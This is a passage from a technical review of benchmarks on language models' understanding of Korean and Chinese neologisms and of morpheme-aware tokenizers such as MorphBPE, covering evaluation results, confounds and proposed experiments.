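| Solar 10.7B | 38.0 | 36.7 | 9.76 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Average of all nine | 47.3 | 45.0 | 26.87 | 5.9 | 7.2 |

The F1 score combines the share of true source words that the model found with the share of its answers that were right. It counts a word only if it is in the correct position. GPT-5.4 expanded 오하운 as "today", "lower body" and "exercise". This gets two of the three words right, for a score of 0.67. No model reached an average of 50 out of 100. Larger models and models focused on Korean did not reliably score higher. EXAONE 4.0, a Korean–English model with 32 billion parameters, scored no better than its 7.8-billion-parameter predecessor.

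The task is hard for people too. Lee and colleagues gave 50 of the words to twenty native speakers. The ten who had studied linguistics scored 63.4, and the other ten scored 50.2. GPT-5.4 scored 51.0 on the same words, about the same as the speakers who had not studied linguistics.

헬스닥 (*helseudak*) blends 헬 "hell" with 코스닥, the KOSDAQ stock market, but GPT-5.4 split it one syllable too late and read it as 헬스 "health" plus 닥터 "doctor". In its other two published mistakes, GPT-5.4 split the word correctly but expanded it wrongly. In 오하운 it took 하 for the start of "lower body" instead of "day", and in 스팔로미 it took 스 for "spoiler" instead of "thread", although it recognized "follow me" in the rest. Better splitting could have helped with 헬스닥 but not with the other two words.

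The models did better at defining the words than at identifying their source words, but the scale inflates the scores of weak definitions. A neat but completely wrong definition can still get five of the ten points, three for style and two for matching the neutral tone of the reference. GPT-5.4's score of 7.5 therefore doesn't mean that it defined three quarters of the words correctly.

### What a particle costs

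Lee and colleagues tested two versions of the gap-filling task, one with a particle attached to every option and one with the particles left in the sentence. All nine models did worse with the particle attached, by 2.2 points on average. Lee and colleagues suggest that particles make it harder for a model to separate an unfamiliar word from its grammar.

Some or all of the 2.2 points could also come from the loss of a grammatical clue. Several Korean particles change form to suit the word before them. The object particle, for example, is 를 after a vowel and 을 after a consonant. If the sentence keeps 를 after the gap, a model can rule out options that end in a consonant, such as 오하운. That clue disappears when every option includes its own matching particle. The two explanations can't be separated with this design.

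Ismayilzada and colleagues found that GPT-4 had trouble with invented Turkish and Finnish stems. This difficulty is closer to the problem of attaching grammar to a new word. The stems were not abbreviations, so novelty alone can cause trouble.

### Words from before and after the training cutoff

Kim and colleagues collected 4,271 new Korean words from reference books, newspapers, online posts, video comments and search results, and recorded the year of each word's earliest known use. They then tested 21 models, 13 proprietary and eight with open weights. For each model, they separated the words that appeared before its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, from those that appeared later, a comparison that KoNeoBench doesn't make. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

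| Task | Proprietary, older words | Proprietary, newer words | Open, older words | Open, newer words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the word from its form alone | 34.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| Define it with one usage sentence | 51.7 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 15.3 |
| Choose the word for a gap, from four options | 91.1 | 83.3 | 76.5 | 59.8 |
| Say how the word was formed | 53.9 | 48.5 | 26.5 | 27.1 |
| Say how it was formed, given its definition | 57.2 | 59.3 | 25.1 | 31.1 |

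Proprietary models defined about a third of the older words and a ninth of the newer ones. Adding one sentence that contained the word raised these rates by 17 percentage points for older words and 20 for newer ones. Not all the words had a usage sentence, so the results with and without one cover slightly different lists. A cleaner comparison uses only the words that a proprietary model could not define without context. Given one sentence, it defined 39.8 percent of those that predated its cutoff and 25.8 percent of the later ones.

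Filling the gap was much easier than defining the word, because models could compare the options with the sentence and reject those that didn't fit. Proprietary models chose correctly 85.9 percent of the time even on words they couldn't define. This is one reason to distrust multiple-choice scores as evidence that a model has understood a new word.

Some features of the test lower the scores. Kim and colleagues told models to answer "don't know" instead of guessing, but counted that answer as wrong. A low score therefore partly reflects words the model declined to define, which is better for a user than a confident misreading. The researchers also ran most of the reasoning models at their lowest setting. A model that wrote out possible expansions of each syllable might do better, as reasoning models do when they spell out tokens letter by letter.

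Each word is dated by the earliest use that a search can find, but people may have used it before then, so some of the "newer" words may have been in the training text. Few words are recent enough to test the newest models. There were 82 for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training text ends in February 2026.

The method of formation made a clear difference. These are the averages of the proprietary models on older words.

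| Formation | Example | Defined, word alone (%) | Defined, with a usage sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word plus affix | 하이볼족 "highball tribe" | 39.4 | 55.5 |
| Compound of whole words | 폭염거지 "heat-wave pauper" | 36.0 | 51.5 |
| Blend | 호캉스 | 28.0 | 50.6 |
| Abbreviation | 갑분싸 | 23.1 | 41.3 |

With a sentence of context, the model became nearly as good at handling blends as compounds, but it remained much worse at abbreviations. A blend usually keeps a recognisable part of at least one word, so a sentence that mentions hotels may be enough to work out the rest. An initial syllable in an abbreviation seldom narrows the choice that much.

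Models are better at forming a neologism from its source words than at identifying the source words of an existing one. Kim and colleagues took neologisms that the models couldn't define, gave them the source words, and asked them to coin a word. On a small set of words, the models used the same method of formation as the original coiners in 82 percent of cases, so they reproduce fairly well how Korean speakers build such words. On a larger set, the proprietary models produced the exact word only 37 percent of the time.

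Some errors look like mistakes about where one word ends and the next begins. Models read 내세가불, which abbreviates a phrase, as the two ordinary words 내세 "next life" and 가불 "advance on wages". They also mistook the acronym in 타코트레이드, "TACO trade", for the food. Both misreadings are hard to catch because they are valid Korean.

### Why a definition barely helps with familiar words

In the last two rows of the larger table, the model chose how a word was formed, for example by compounding, blending or abbreviation. Giving proprietary models a definition raised their accuracy by 10.8 points on newer words but only 3.3 on older ones. With the definition, they did slightly better on words they had never seen than on words from their training period. Kim and colleagues conclude that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct, even with the right definition.

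The 3.3-point gain is the net effect of answers that changed in both directions. Adding the definition changed the model's answers from wrong to right on 12.0 percent of the older words and from right to wrong on 8.6 percent, while 34.2 percent stayed wrong. The definition added 5.3 points on older words that the model couldn't define by itself and 0.2 points on those it had already defined correctly.

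That last figure has a simpler explanation than resistance. A definition adds no information when a model can already define the word, so there is no reason to expect its answer to change. Models that can define a word still misjudge how it was formed, and this does need explaining. A person can use "laser" correctly for years without knowing that it is an acronym, and a model that has learned 갑분싸 as a whole is in the same position.

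In a further test, Kim and colleagues gave four models the source words along with the definition. This corrected between 20 and 32 percent of the older words that the models had still gotten wrong, but it lowered Claude Sonnet 5's overall accuracy from 80.9 to 70.6 percent. Many of the persistent errors confused compounds with affixed words or blends with abbreviations, categories that human annotators also disagree about. Kim and colleagues infer that the remaining errors don't come from the model failing to work out a word's parts. Every model used its usual tokens throughout, so the test doesn't show how a different tokenizer would have affected the results.

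### Chinese, where the cuts are usually clean

Chinese tokens rarely split a morpheme, so if such splits were the main reason that models misread new words, Chinese neologisms should be fairly easy for them.

*CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 Chinese neologisms collected up to January 2026. The best model, Kimi-K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, defined 67.7 percent correctly, and GPT-5.1 defined 50.9 percent. Most of the open models defined fewer than 40 percent. The models answered without writing out their reasoning.

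Many of these words are misleading even when the tokenizer splits them correctly. 雨女无瓜 (*yǔ nǚ wú guā*), literally "rain", "woman", "without", "melon", is a playful respelling of the similar-sounding 与你无关 (*yǔ nǐ wú guān*), "none of your business". Each character is a separate morpheme with a clear meaning, but only 无 ("without") is relevant to what the phrase means. Understanding the rest requires knowing how the characters sound, and tokens don't encode pronunciation.

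Another pair of categories provides a rough natural experiment, because both contain short strings of Latin letters that a tokenizer treats in much the same way. Chinese internet users abbreviate Chinese phrases to the first letters of their spelling in Latin script, so *yǒngyuǎn de shén*, "forever legendary", becomes *yyds*. They also use abbreviations of English phrases, such as *ACG* for "anime, comics, games". The table shows the percentage of correct definitions.

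| Model | Abbreviated Chinese phrases | Abbreviated English phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 76.6 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.4 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.0 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 21.9 | 63.8 |

Every model except Kimi did much better on the English abbreviations than on the Chinese ones, while Kimi did about equally well on both. Differences in the models' training data can explain this pattern much better than differences in tokens can. The comparison isn't exact, since there were 192 Chinese abbreviations and only 58 English ones, and the English ones may be more common.

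Tokenization is a more plausible cause of errors in one small category, words formed by splitting a character into its visual parts, as when 行 "okay" becomes 彳亍. The parts are rare characters, which a tokenizer is more likely to encode as bytes. Scores ranged from 0 to 82.6 percent, the widest spread of any category, but the category has only 23 words, too few to support a conclusion.

Zhao and colleagues also found that models can define a respelled phrase correctly without being able to recover the original. For each phrase a model had defined correctly, they asked it for the original phrase, giving a sentence for context. Kimi-K2.5 failed on 27.9 percent of these and Gemma 3 27B on 54.1 percent, usually by giving a paraphrase. For 石乐志, a respelling of 失了智 "lose one's wits", Kimi gave the right meaning but offered 失智 "dementia" as the source. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training text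 often shows a new word in use but seldom next to the phrase it came from.

In the Korean results, a model that can't name the source words of 갑분싸 hasn't necessarily misread it. Asking for a definition tests misreading more directly than asking for the source words, which tests whether the model can break the word into its parts. The model may need to do that for a word that is new to it, but not for one it has learned whole.

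### Weighing the causes

Several explanations compete, and the benchmarks separate some of them better than others.

The training cutoff has the clearest effect. Proprietary models defined three times as many words from before their cutoff as from after it. Kim and colleagues examined five models more closely, and each defined only 13 to 30 percent of the words from its own cutoff year, however strong it was overall. On 53 words newer than its training text, GPT-5.6 Sol defined 23 percent when given only the word, 42 percent with a usage sentence and 70 percent with a web search. But the cutoff doesn't explain every failure, because proprietary models also failed to define two thirds of the older words.

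Rarity probably accounts for much of the rest. Words that were at most a year old at a model's cutoff had a median of six mentions in the corpus that Kim and colleagues searched, compared with fourteen for words at least five years old. Among words of similar age, models did better on those with more mentions. Among words with equal mentions, models scored about 3.5 points higher for each additional year of age. The corpus only approximates the models' training data, so part of this age effect may be due to rarity that the count missed.

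The best evidence on how deleting parts of a word or phrase affects models comes from words that appeared after the training cutoff. A model has presumably read none of them, so differences in rarity can't explain the results. Proprietary models correctly defined 19.5 percent of the new words whose parts make the meaning transparent and 1.9 percent of the most opaque ones. When a model has only a word's form to go on, it therefore matters a great deal how much of the meaning the form preserves. Abbreviations tend to be opaque because they drop so much of the original, and among equally transparent words, the method of formation made less difference.

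None of these benchmarks varied tokenization, but the indirect evidence suggests it plays a modest role. Adding a usage sentence or a search result improves definitions by 20 points or more without changing the word itself, so the tokens can't be making the word unreadable. Context could still be compensating for poor tokens, though, and a model with better tokens might need less context. The particle effect is the only result that points towards segmentation, and it is small and has another possible explanation. These results don't show that the tokenizer is unimportant, and its influence may be larger when a small open model reads a rare word with a particle attached. Filters face this situation when they have to recognise new insults.

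Usage sentences also differ in how much they reveal about a word's meaning. Zhao and colleagues tested 1,058 words that three strong models had all failed to define. Given one usage sentence, the models defined 37 to 50 percent of them, and given three, 53 to 67 percent. But another language model, which was given the definitions, had written the sentences, and people had then filtered them, so the sentences may reveal more than an ordinary post would. Kim and colleagues mostly used sentences that people had published, and checked that each one used the word in the right sense without defining it.

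### An experiment that would separate them

Di Marco and Fraser write in *Subword Segmentation in LLMs* that the ideal test would be to train models like GPT on differently segmented text and measure how well each captures word meanings, but that this is computationally infeasible. Instead, they grouped words by whether GPT-4o's tokenizer splits them at morpheme boundaries and whether it splits the forms of one word the same way, then compared the model's performance across the groups. This method tests a real large model, but the groups contain different words, and the words that the tokenizer splits well may also be more common or more regular.

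An easier test on existing open models would keep the word the same and change its tokens, as Ghosh and Jyothi did with whole prompts. A researcher could give a model 호캉스를 once in its normal tokens and once as 호+캉스+를, always with a usage sentence, because open models can define almost no newer words without one. If the second version produced better definitions, the normal split would be doing harm. Worse definitions would be inconclusive, because the model may be unused to the new split. The sample would also have to be large. KoAGE tested Qwen3 8B on 127 newer words with a usage sentence, which gives a margin of error of about six points either way, and the particle effect in KoNeoBench was about two points.

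A decisive test would be to train small models from scratch on Korean text that contains invented words, such as 우캉스, "a holiday at a post office", from 우체국 "post office" and 바캉스 "holiday". No model could have seen such words before, and the researcher would control everything about them.

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer | ordinary BPE, one that always separates particles, one that splits blocks into jamo |
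| How often the word appears in training | 0, 1, 10 or 100 sentences |
| Deleted material | the blend 우캉스, or the full compound 우체국바캉스 |
| Grammar | with a particle or without |

Only the first row needs separate models. The other three can vary from word to word within one training text, so three tokenizers with five training runs each would take fifteen models. Jang and colleagues trained many more than that, at about 120 million parameters, for their study of text encodings. Models of that size write poor definitions, so the test would have to compare the probabilities they give to two sentences, only one of which fits the invented meaning.

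Words with no training sentences stand in for words that appeared after the training cutoff. If rarity matters, scores should rise with the number of training sentences under all three tokenizers. If deletion matters, models should score higher on the full compounds than on the blends at every count, and most clearly at zero. If tokenization matters, the models should score differently on the same word at the same count, and the tokenizer that separates particles should help most when a particle is present. I expect its advantage to be largest at one or ten sentences, because with none a model has little to learn from, and with a hundred it can probably learn almost any fixed sequence of tokens. Results from small models would show whether these problems exist, but not how well a much larger model could overcome them.

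## Tokenizers that follow morphemes

Ordinary BPE finds some morpheme borders, as in ev+ler. *Subword-Based Comparative Linguistics across 242 Languages Using Wikipedia Glottosets* (2026) reports that in 15 languages, BPE's cuts matched morpheme borders 62 to 181 percent better than random cuts did, with the best results in German and Hungarian. To find more of the borders, developers have to supply them using annotated word lists, grammar programs, dictionaries or statistical tools.

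Researchers who build tokenizers that follow morphemes usually report that their models improve by a few points, but those who compare existing tokenizers across many languages find that how closely a tokenizer follows morphemes predicts very little about how well a model performs. The two groups disagree partly because they measure different things.

### Forbidding merges across borders

*MorphBPE* (Asgari, El Kheir and colleagues, 2026) changes one step of BPE training. The program first divides the training text into morphemes, then merges the most frequent pairs as usual but skips any pair that crosses a morpheme boundary. In the toy corpus of five Turkish words, the first three merges (ev, er and ler) stay the same because each lies inside a morpheme. The fourth would normally join ev and ler, which occur together 6 times. MorphBPE skips that pair and merges one that occurs only twice,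 such as d+e, which happens to produce the suffix *-de* "in".

The finished tokenizer is an ordinary list of merges, so existing software can run it unchanged, but it has no information about morpheme borders in new text. Turkish *güler* "laughs" consists of the stem *gül-* and the ending *-er*. The merges e+r and l+er, both permitted in training, split it into g+ü+ler, which moves the last letter of the stem into the token for the plural ending *-ler*.

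*MoVoC* (2025) applies the same rule to Amharic and Tigrinya, with a 32,000-entry vocabulary for each. The rule blocked 335,638 merges in Amharic and 104,964 in Tigrinya. Even so, the tokenizer split መምህርነት, roughly "being a teacher", into መምህ+ርነት, as plain BPE did. WordPiece, which uses no morpheme information, produced መምህር+ነት, "teacher" plus "-hood". The reference analysis splits the word a third way, leaving "-hood" attached to part of the root. Morpheme-annotated data is scarce and not always reliable. MoVoC had 10,293 annotated records for Amharic and 6,692 for Tigrinya.

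The first version of *MorphBPE*, by Asgari, El Kheir and Sadraei Javaheri (2025), used from 571,495 segmented words in English to 1.4 million in Arabic. A program called Farasa had segmented a million of the Arabic words automatically. For each of four languages, the researchers trained models with 300 million and one billion parameters, once with plain BPE and once with MorphBPE, using the same vocabulary size. They also measured how consistently each tokenizer treats related words. A tokenizer scores 1 if words share a token exactly when they share a morpheme.

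| Language | Vocabulary | Consistency, BPE | Consistency, MorphBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96,000 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Russian | 64,000 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Hungarian | 24,000 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Arabic | 96,000 | 0.00 | 0.66 |

Hungarian, the agglutinative language in the set, gained the most. The scores are rough because the samples of word pairs were small and some scores varied widely between samples. The researchers also chose the vocabulary sizes at which MorphBPE matched morphemes best, which may have put plain BPE at a disadvantage.

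The models with MorphBPE had a lower training loss in all four languages. Loss is the average surprise per token, so a tokenizer can lower it simply by using more tokens. If predicting a word takes 12 bits, three tokens average 4 bits each and four tokens average 3, though the model is no better at predicting the word. MorphBPE uses slightly more tokens per word than BPE. The 2026 version reports that MorphBPE's tokens are not materially shorter and that token length can't explain the gain. It also adds a more convincing test on Belebele, a set of reading questions in many languages, where MorphBPE significantly improved results in Russian and Arabic. The Arabic-centred model in *Fanar* (2025) uses MorphBPE and is one of the few released models with a tokenizer of this kind.

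### Restoring base forms in Korean

A rule about merges can't separate a Korean ending that shares a syllable block with its stem. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Morpheme Matters*, solve this by rewriting the text before they cut it. (This is a different group from the one that made KoNeoBench.)

The morphological analyzer MeCab-ko replaces each morpheme with its base form. 즐거운 "joyful" becomes 즐겁+ㄴ, and 즐겁다 "is joyful" becomes 즐겁+다, so both words start with the same stem. The tokenizer then puts one mark before the first morpheme of each word and a different mark before each later morpheme. During BPE training, a marked character can only come first in a token, so no token can cross a morpheme boundary. In a small example, plain BPE joined the end of 학교 "school" to the subject particle 가, producing 교가, which is also the word for "school song". The new tokenizer kept 가 separate.

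Lee and colleagues trained a 41-million-parameter BERT, a type of model that analyses text instead of writing it, on about 4.5 gigabytes of Korean. They compared three tokenizers with 32,000 entries each, including plain BPE and a 2020 method that splits words at morpheme borders but keeps them as written.

| Task | BPE | Borders only | Borders and base forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a text (F1) | 65.1 | 66.4 | 69.3 |
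| Rating the similarity of sentences | 63.0 | 68.3 | 69.5 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 64.5 | 67.3 | 68.6 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 61.1 | 59.2 | 62.7 |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | 85.0 | 86.1 | 85.7 |

The new tokenizer also used 19 percent fewer tokens than the 2020 method, which inserts an extra token between words. When Lee and colleagues removed only the base forms, scores fell on all five tasks, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Part of the gain therefore comes from giving different forms of a morpheme the same token, not only from splitting words at morpheme boundaries.

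The new tokenizer did worse than the 2020 method only on the film reviews. Lee and colleagues blame the many newly coined words, abbreviations and typing errors in the reviews, which the grammar program often analyses wrongly. So a tokenizer that depends on such a program is least reliable on the words that models already find hardest.

Writing text would also be difficult, because a program would have to turn 즐겁+ㄴ back into 즐거운. Lee and colleagues expect simple rules to be enough but have not tested this. Some information may also be lost for good. Korean writers can spell "did" as 했다 or 하였다, and if the grammar program reduces both to the same morphemes, the tokens don't show which one the writer chose.

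### A dictionary of Turkish roots and suffixes

Bayram and colleagues tested how well their Turkish tokenizer can turn its tokens back into text. The tokenizer combines a dictionary with BPE. The dictionary gives all forms of a suffix one token number and maps 22,231 root forms to 20,000 numbers, so *kitap* and *kitab-* "book" count as one root. For each word, the tokenizer looks for the longest matching root and then for a chain of suffixes that accounts for the rest. If it finds none, it splits the whole word with BPE, which has another 12,696 entries.

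Tokenizers that rely on a dictionary of morphemes handle new words poorly. If a Turkish dictionary lacks *selfie*, the whole plural *selfieler* goes to BPE, so even the familiar plural suffix *-ler* may lose its usual token. Ambiguous words are also a problem. *Evin* can mean "your house" or "of the house", and a tokenizer that processes one word at a time can't determine which is meant.

To restore the text, a program chooses the form of each suffix using five sound rules, including vowel harmony. It reproduced 66,200 of 66,547 words exactly, or 99.48 percent. At that rate, a 500-word page would contain two or three changed words. The wrong form *saatlarda* that Şakar found is an ordinary error with a loanword, although Bayram and colleagues describe the remaining failures as inherent ambiguities of Turkish.

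The tokenizer also uses more tokens per word than three Turkish BPE tokenizers with the same vocabulary size, 2.91 against 1.82 to 1.99. Not counting the full stop, it splits the sentence about proverbs into 29 tokens, while GPT-4o's tokenizer splits it into 31. It keeps every stem in that sentence whole, including *kazan* in *kazanan*, but it produces the plural as *leri* in one word and *ler* in another, so the same suffix still has two tokens.

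Bayram and colleagues then trained four models from random starting values. The models had the same 300-million-parameter design but different tokenizers, and each learned to imitate the sentence vectors of an existing model.

| Test | Dictionary tokenizer | Three BPE tokenizers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (correlation with human ratings × 100) | 51.4 | 43.0–46.6 |
| Average of 26 Turkish tasks | 39.6 | 34.9–35.9 |
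| Telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences (%) | 61.2 | 50.8–52.7 |

The gains were largest in similarity and search and small in classification. In the grammar test, where guessing scores 50 percent, the dictionary tokenizer's results ranged from 99.7 percent on determiners (words such as "this") to 25.5 percent on quantifiers (words such as "every"). Bayram and colleagues trained only one model with each tokenizer. They argue that beating three baselines on several tests makes luck implausible. However, all the tests use the same trained model for each tokenizer, so one lucky run could raise the scores on all of them.

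### Cutting first with Morfessor

Most languages have no root dictionary or grammar program of this quality. Morfessor needs only a plain list of words. It searches for a set of pieces that describes the list compactly, so strings that recur in many words tend to become pieces. A tokenizer can then learn its vocabulary from the pieces instead of from whole words.

Vemula and colleagues tested morpheme-based splitting in Telugu, an agglutinative language, by training BERT models with 8.5 million parameters on 10 million sentences. Splitting words with Morfessor before applying BPE raised the average score across a set of language tasks by 1.5 to 2.2 points, depending on vocabulary size. Splitting them with a Telugu grammar program helped less, and at the largest vocabulary size it slightly lowered the average.

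Two Telugu words show why the gain is small. With Morfessor, BPE no longer splits the stem of *ādhārapaḍatāmu* "we depend", but it still puts tense and person in one token. The word *ārthikābhivṛddhiki* "for economic development" has one suffix, *-ki*. BPE alone separates the suffix but also splits the stem in two places. Adding Morfessor introduces a third split in the stem, which separates a consonant from its vowel sign.

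Some researchers instead build morphemes into the byte encoding of the text, a method that belongs with byte-level models.

### Measuring alignment

Morphological alignment measures how closely a tokenizer's cuts match morpheme boundaries. Precision is the share of the tokenizer's cuts that fall on a morpheme boundary, and recall is the share of morpheme boundaries where the tokenizer cuts. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

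Take *günümüze* "to our day", which consists of gün-ümüz-e and has true borders after its third and seventh letters.

| Cut | Cuts made | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gün+ümüz+e | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| gün+ümüze | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| gün+ümü+ze (GPT-4o) | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| g+ü+n+ü+m+ü+z+e | 7 | 2 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| günümüze (three Turkish tokenizers) | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |

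Splitting a word into single letters gives perfect recall of morpheme boundaries, so recall alone favors tokenizers that split words too much. An unsplit word gets the lowest recall, even though a common word with its own token probably causes no trouble. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to count unsplit words as correct, count them as wrong or leave them out.

Whether uncut words count as correct can reverse a ranking of tokenizers. Land and Meister (2026) compared standard English BPE with versions that mark the borders between words differently. When uncut words counted as correct, the standard tokenizer scored 0.19 and the new ones about 0.66. When uncut words were left out, the scores were 0.11 and 0.05. The new tokenizers left about 65 percent of the test words whole, and the standard one only 8 percent. Putting a space before each test word, as in running text, raised the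 standard tokenizer's score from 0.19 to 0.70.

### Seventy languages

*Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025) is the broadest test of whether alignment predicts performance. It measured how closely the tokenizers of five model families (BLOOM, XGLM, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3) follow morphemes, then compared the results with the models' published scores on seven tasks, including reasoning, topic classification and subject–verb agreement. The models ranged from 560 million to 70 billion parameters.

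Alignment explained 2.4 percent of the variation in scores when Arnett and colleagues measured it as recall and 0.5 percent when they measured it as precision. Models also tended to do slightly worse in languages whose words their tokenizers cut more accurately. One plausible reason is that a tokenizer cuts poorly covered languages into many small pieces, which raises recall, and the model is weak in those languages anyway. Arnett and colleagues allowed for model size and each language's share of the training text, but for several models they had only estimates of those shares, which Hayase and colleagues had derived from the tokenizers.

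Arnett and colleagues used coarse reference cuts. They compared each word with its dictionary form, took the shared part as the stem, and treated whatever came before or after it as one prefix or one suffix. This works for *launched*, which becomes launch+ed, but it splits Turkish *evlerimizde* "in our houses" into ev+lerimizde. A tokenizer that correctly produced ev+ler+imiz+de would have perfect recall but a precision of one third, because two of its three cuts would count as mistakes. The method also excludes irregular forms, and it left too few words in Arabic, Hebrew, Amharic, Chinese, Vietnamese and Thai to include those languages.

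The study is good evidence that this measure can't be used to choose a tokenizer, which was its main question. It is weaker evidence about whether splitting words more accurately would help models with agglutinative languages, since the measure handles those languages worst. Arnett and colleagues say their results are not conclusive on the wider question.

### BPE or Unigram in Telugu

Vemula and colleagues avoided most of these problems by training their own models and changing only the tokenizer between them. They also made a full set of reference segmentations for more than 7,000 Telugu words. The table shows the average score across all the Telugu tasks.

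| Tokenizer | 8,192 entries | 16,384 entries | 50,277 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 66.0 | 64.5 | 65.7 |
| BPE | 66.4 | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| Morfessor, then BPE | 68.2 | 67.1 | 67.3 |
| Unigram | 73.3 | 74.8 | 77.3 |
| Morfessor, then Unigram | 73.7 | 74.1 | 75.6 |

Switching from BPE to Unigram raised scores by 7 to 12 points, several times the gain from adding Morfessor to BPE. Adding Morfessor to Unigram barely helped at the smallest vocabulary size and lowered scores at the two larger ones, possibly because Unigram already tends to follow morphemes more closely and leaves less to correct. But neither differences in morpheme alignment nor the number of tokens explained Unigram's lead over BPE, and Vemula and colleagues call the reason an open question.

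Across the 18 Telugu tokenizers that Vemula and colleagues compared, better alignment with morphemes still went with better scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.48. Once they took the choice of BPE or Unigram into account, the link remained only for structure prediction, meaning labelling parts of speech, finding names and working out which words depend on which. This makes sense, because these tasks use the information in word endings most directly. The researchers treat the result as preliminary because they compared only 18 tokenizers.

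The size of Unigram's lead may not carry over to other settings. Plain BPE did no better here than single characters, an unusually poor result that might reflect something specific to this set-up. Land and Meister trained generative models with 298 million parameters using BPE and a variant of Unigram. In English, Korean and Russian, the two kinds of model predicted unseen text about equally well, differing by less than 1 percent. Kudo had also found the two methods about equal in translation.

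### Forming Arabic words

Arabic is a hard test for tokenizers that follow morphemes because its roots and patterns are interleaved, so no sequence of cuts can separate them. In *Morphemes Without Borders*, Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to combine roots with patterns. For example, the root k-t-b and the pattern *mafʿūl* give *maktūb* "written". The test had 130 combinations with real roots and 100 with invented ones, which a model can't have memorized. They also asked the models to attach prefixes and suffixes to a given word.

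They also tested the models' tokenizers on standard Arabic newspaper text that experts had divided into morphemes. Besides border F1, they counted how many morphemes stayed whole within a single token. On this second measure, a word that isn't split at all gets a perfect score.

| Model | Tokens per word | Border F1 | Morphemes kept whole | Real roots | Invented roots | Affixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
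| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 17% | 56% | 97% | 97% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 36% | 33% | 95% | 92% | 88% |
| Fanar | 1.91 | 19% | 49% | 57% | 52% | 44% |
| Qwen3 | 2.11 | 28% | 53% | 43% | 30% | 18% |
| Cohere | 1.92 | 21% | 50% | 44% | 29% | 60% |
| ALLaM | 1.24 | 8% | 84% | 67% | 20% | 69% |
| Llama 3 | 2.15 | 22% | 43% | 26% | 10% | 68% |

Alakeel and colleagues conclude that alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for forming words. GPT-4o is good evidence that it isn't necessary, since the model is nearly perfect on invented roots although its tokenizer misses most morpheme borders. The evidence that alignment isn't sufficient is weaker. It rests mainly on ALLaM, an Arabic-centred model whose tokenizer keeps most morphemes whole only because it rarely splits words. None of the seven tokenizers came close to a good border F1, so the study can't show how well a model with a well-aligned tokenizer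 would do.

Fanar's tokenizer uses MorphBPE, but it matched morpheme borders in standard Arabic less well than the tokenizers of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Cohere. It did somewhat better in Egyptian Arabic, where it ranked third of the seven tokenizers. These results fit MorphBPE's design, which enforces the borders only in training. Fanar was only slightly less accurate on invented roots than on real ones, which could reflect its tokenizer. But Alakeel and colleagues found that adding one worked example to the prompt raised its score on invented roots from 14 to 52 percent, so much of the result depends on how clear the task is to the model.

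GPT-4 and GPT-4o differ from the other models in much more than their tokenizers, and Alakeel and colleagues say that their correlations can't establish causes. Their measurements do show a drawback of relying on grammar programs. Farasa, the program that segmented the Arabic words for MorphBPE, reached a border F1 of 95 percent on newspaper text but only 70 percent on Egyptian Arabic.

### Confounds in comparing languages

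The 70-language study grew out of an earlier one by Arnett and Bergen (2024), *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* They confirmed that models predict agglutinative languages less well than fusional ones and tested three explanations. They found no evidence that poor alignment between tokens and morphemes was responsible. The gap shrank most when languages had equal amounts of training data, adjusted for how many bytes each script needs for the same content.

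Poelman and colleagues reanalysed this work and argue that it can't support those conclusions. The three tests used different vocabulary sizes, training data and sets of languages, with only three languages common to all of them. The adjustment for bytes could have shrunk the gap in the last test, but so could any of these other changes. A fair test would train pairs of models that differ only in the adjustment.

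Averages over language types also hide differences between individual languages. When Poelman and colleagues counted all morpheme boundaries, not just the one after the stem, the F1 of single-language Unigram tokenizers ranged from 16 percent in Portuguese to 56 percent in Hungarian. Neither fusional nor agglutinative languages consistently scored higher.

Poelman and colleagues' other main objection concerns perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. They imagine a Spanish model with a perplexity of 20 on *Sabe jugar al ajedrez*. An English model might score 22 on "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 on "Can you play chess". Both are correct translations, so the choice of translation decides which model appears better.

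Poelman and colleagues propose instead that agglutinative languages are hard to predict because each token can have many different neighbours within a word. In parliamentary text, they counted an average of 2.1 such neighbours in English, 4.0 in German, 6.7 in Hungarian and 7.1 in Finnish. The count needs no annotated words and fits the idea that a long chain of suffixes allows many choices at every step. They have not yet shown that it predicts how well models perform.

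### How both sides can be right

The evidence for following morphemes comes from experiments that change only the tokenizer and keep the language and model the same. The Korean tokenizer beat BPE on all five tasks, by 0.7 to 6.5 points. Telugu, Turkish and the MorphBPE languages also showed gains, and *Exploring morphology-aware tokenization* (Táboas García, Przybyła and Wanner, 2025) reports improvements in Spanish. The evidence against is that alignment with morphemes predicts almost nothing across 70 languages, and that a large model, GPT-4o, forms invented Arabic words almost perfectly without it.

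These results are compatible because a comparison across languages can easily miss an effect of this size. A measure that explains 2.4 percent of the variation correlates with the scores at about 0.15 in magnitude. If scores differ between languages and tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented but realistic figure), a typical difference in alignment would correspond to about 2 points, similar to what Morfessor added to BPE in Telugu. The weak correlation doesn't rule out a useful effect, but its negative sign doesn't support one.

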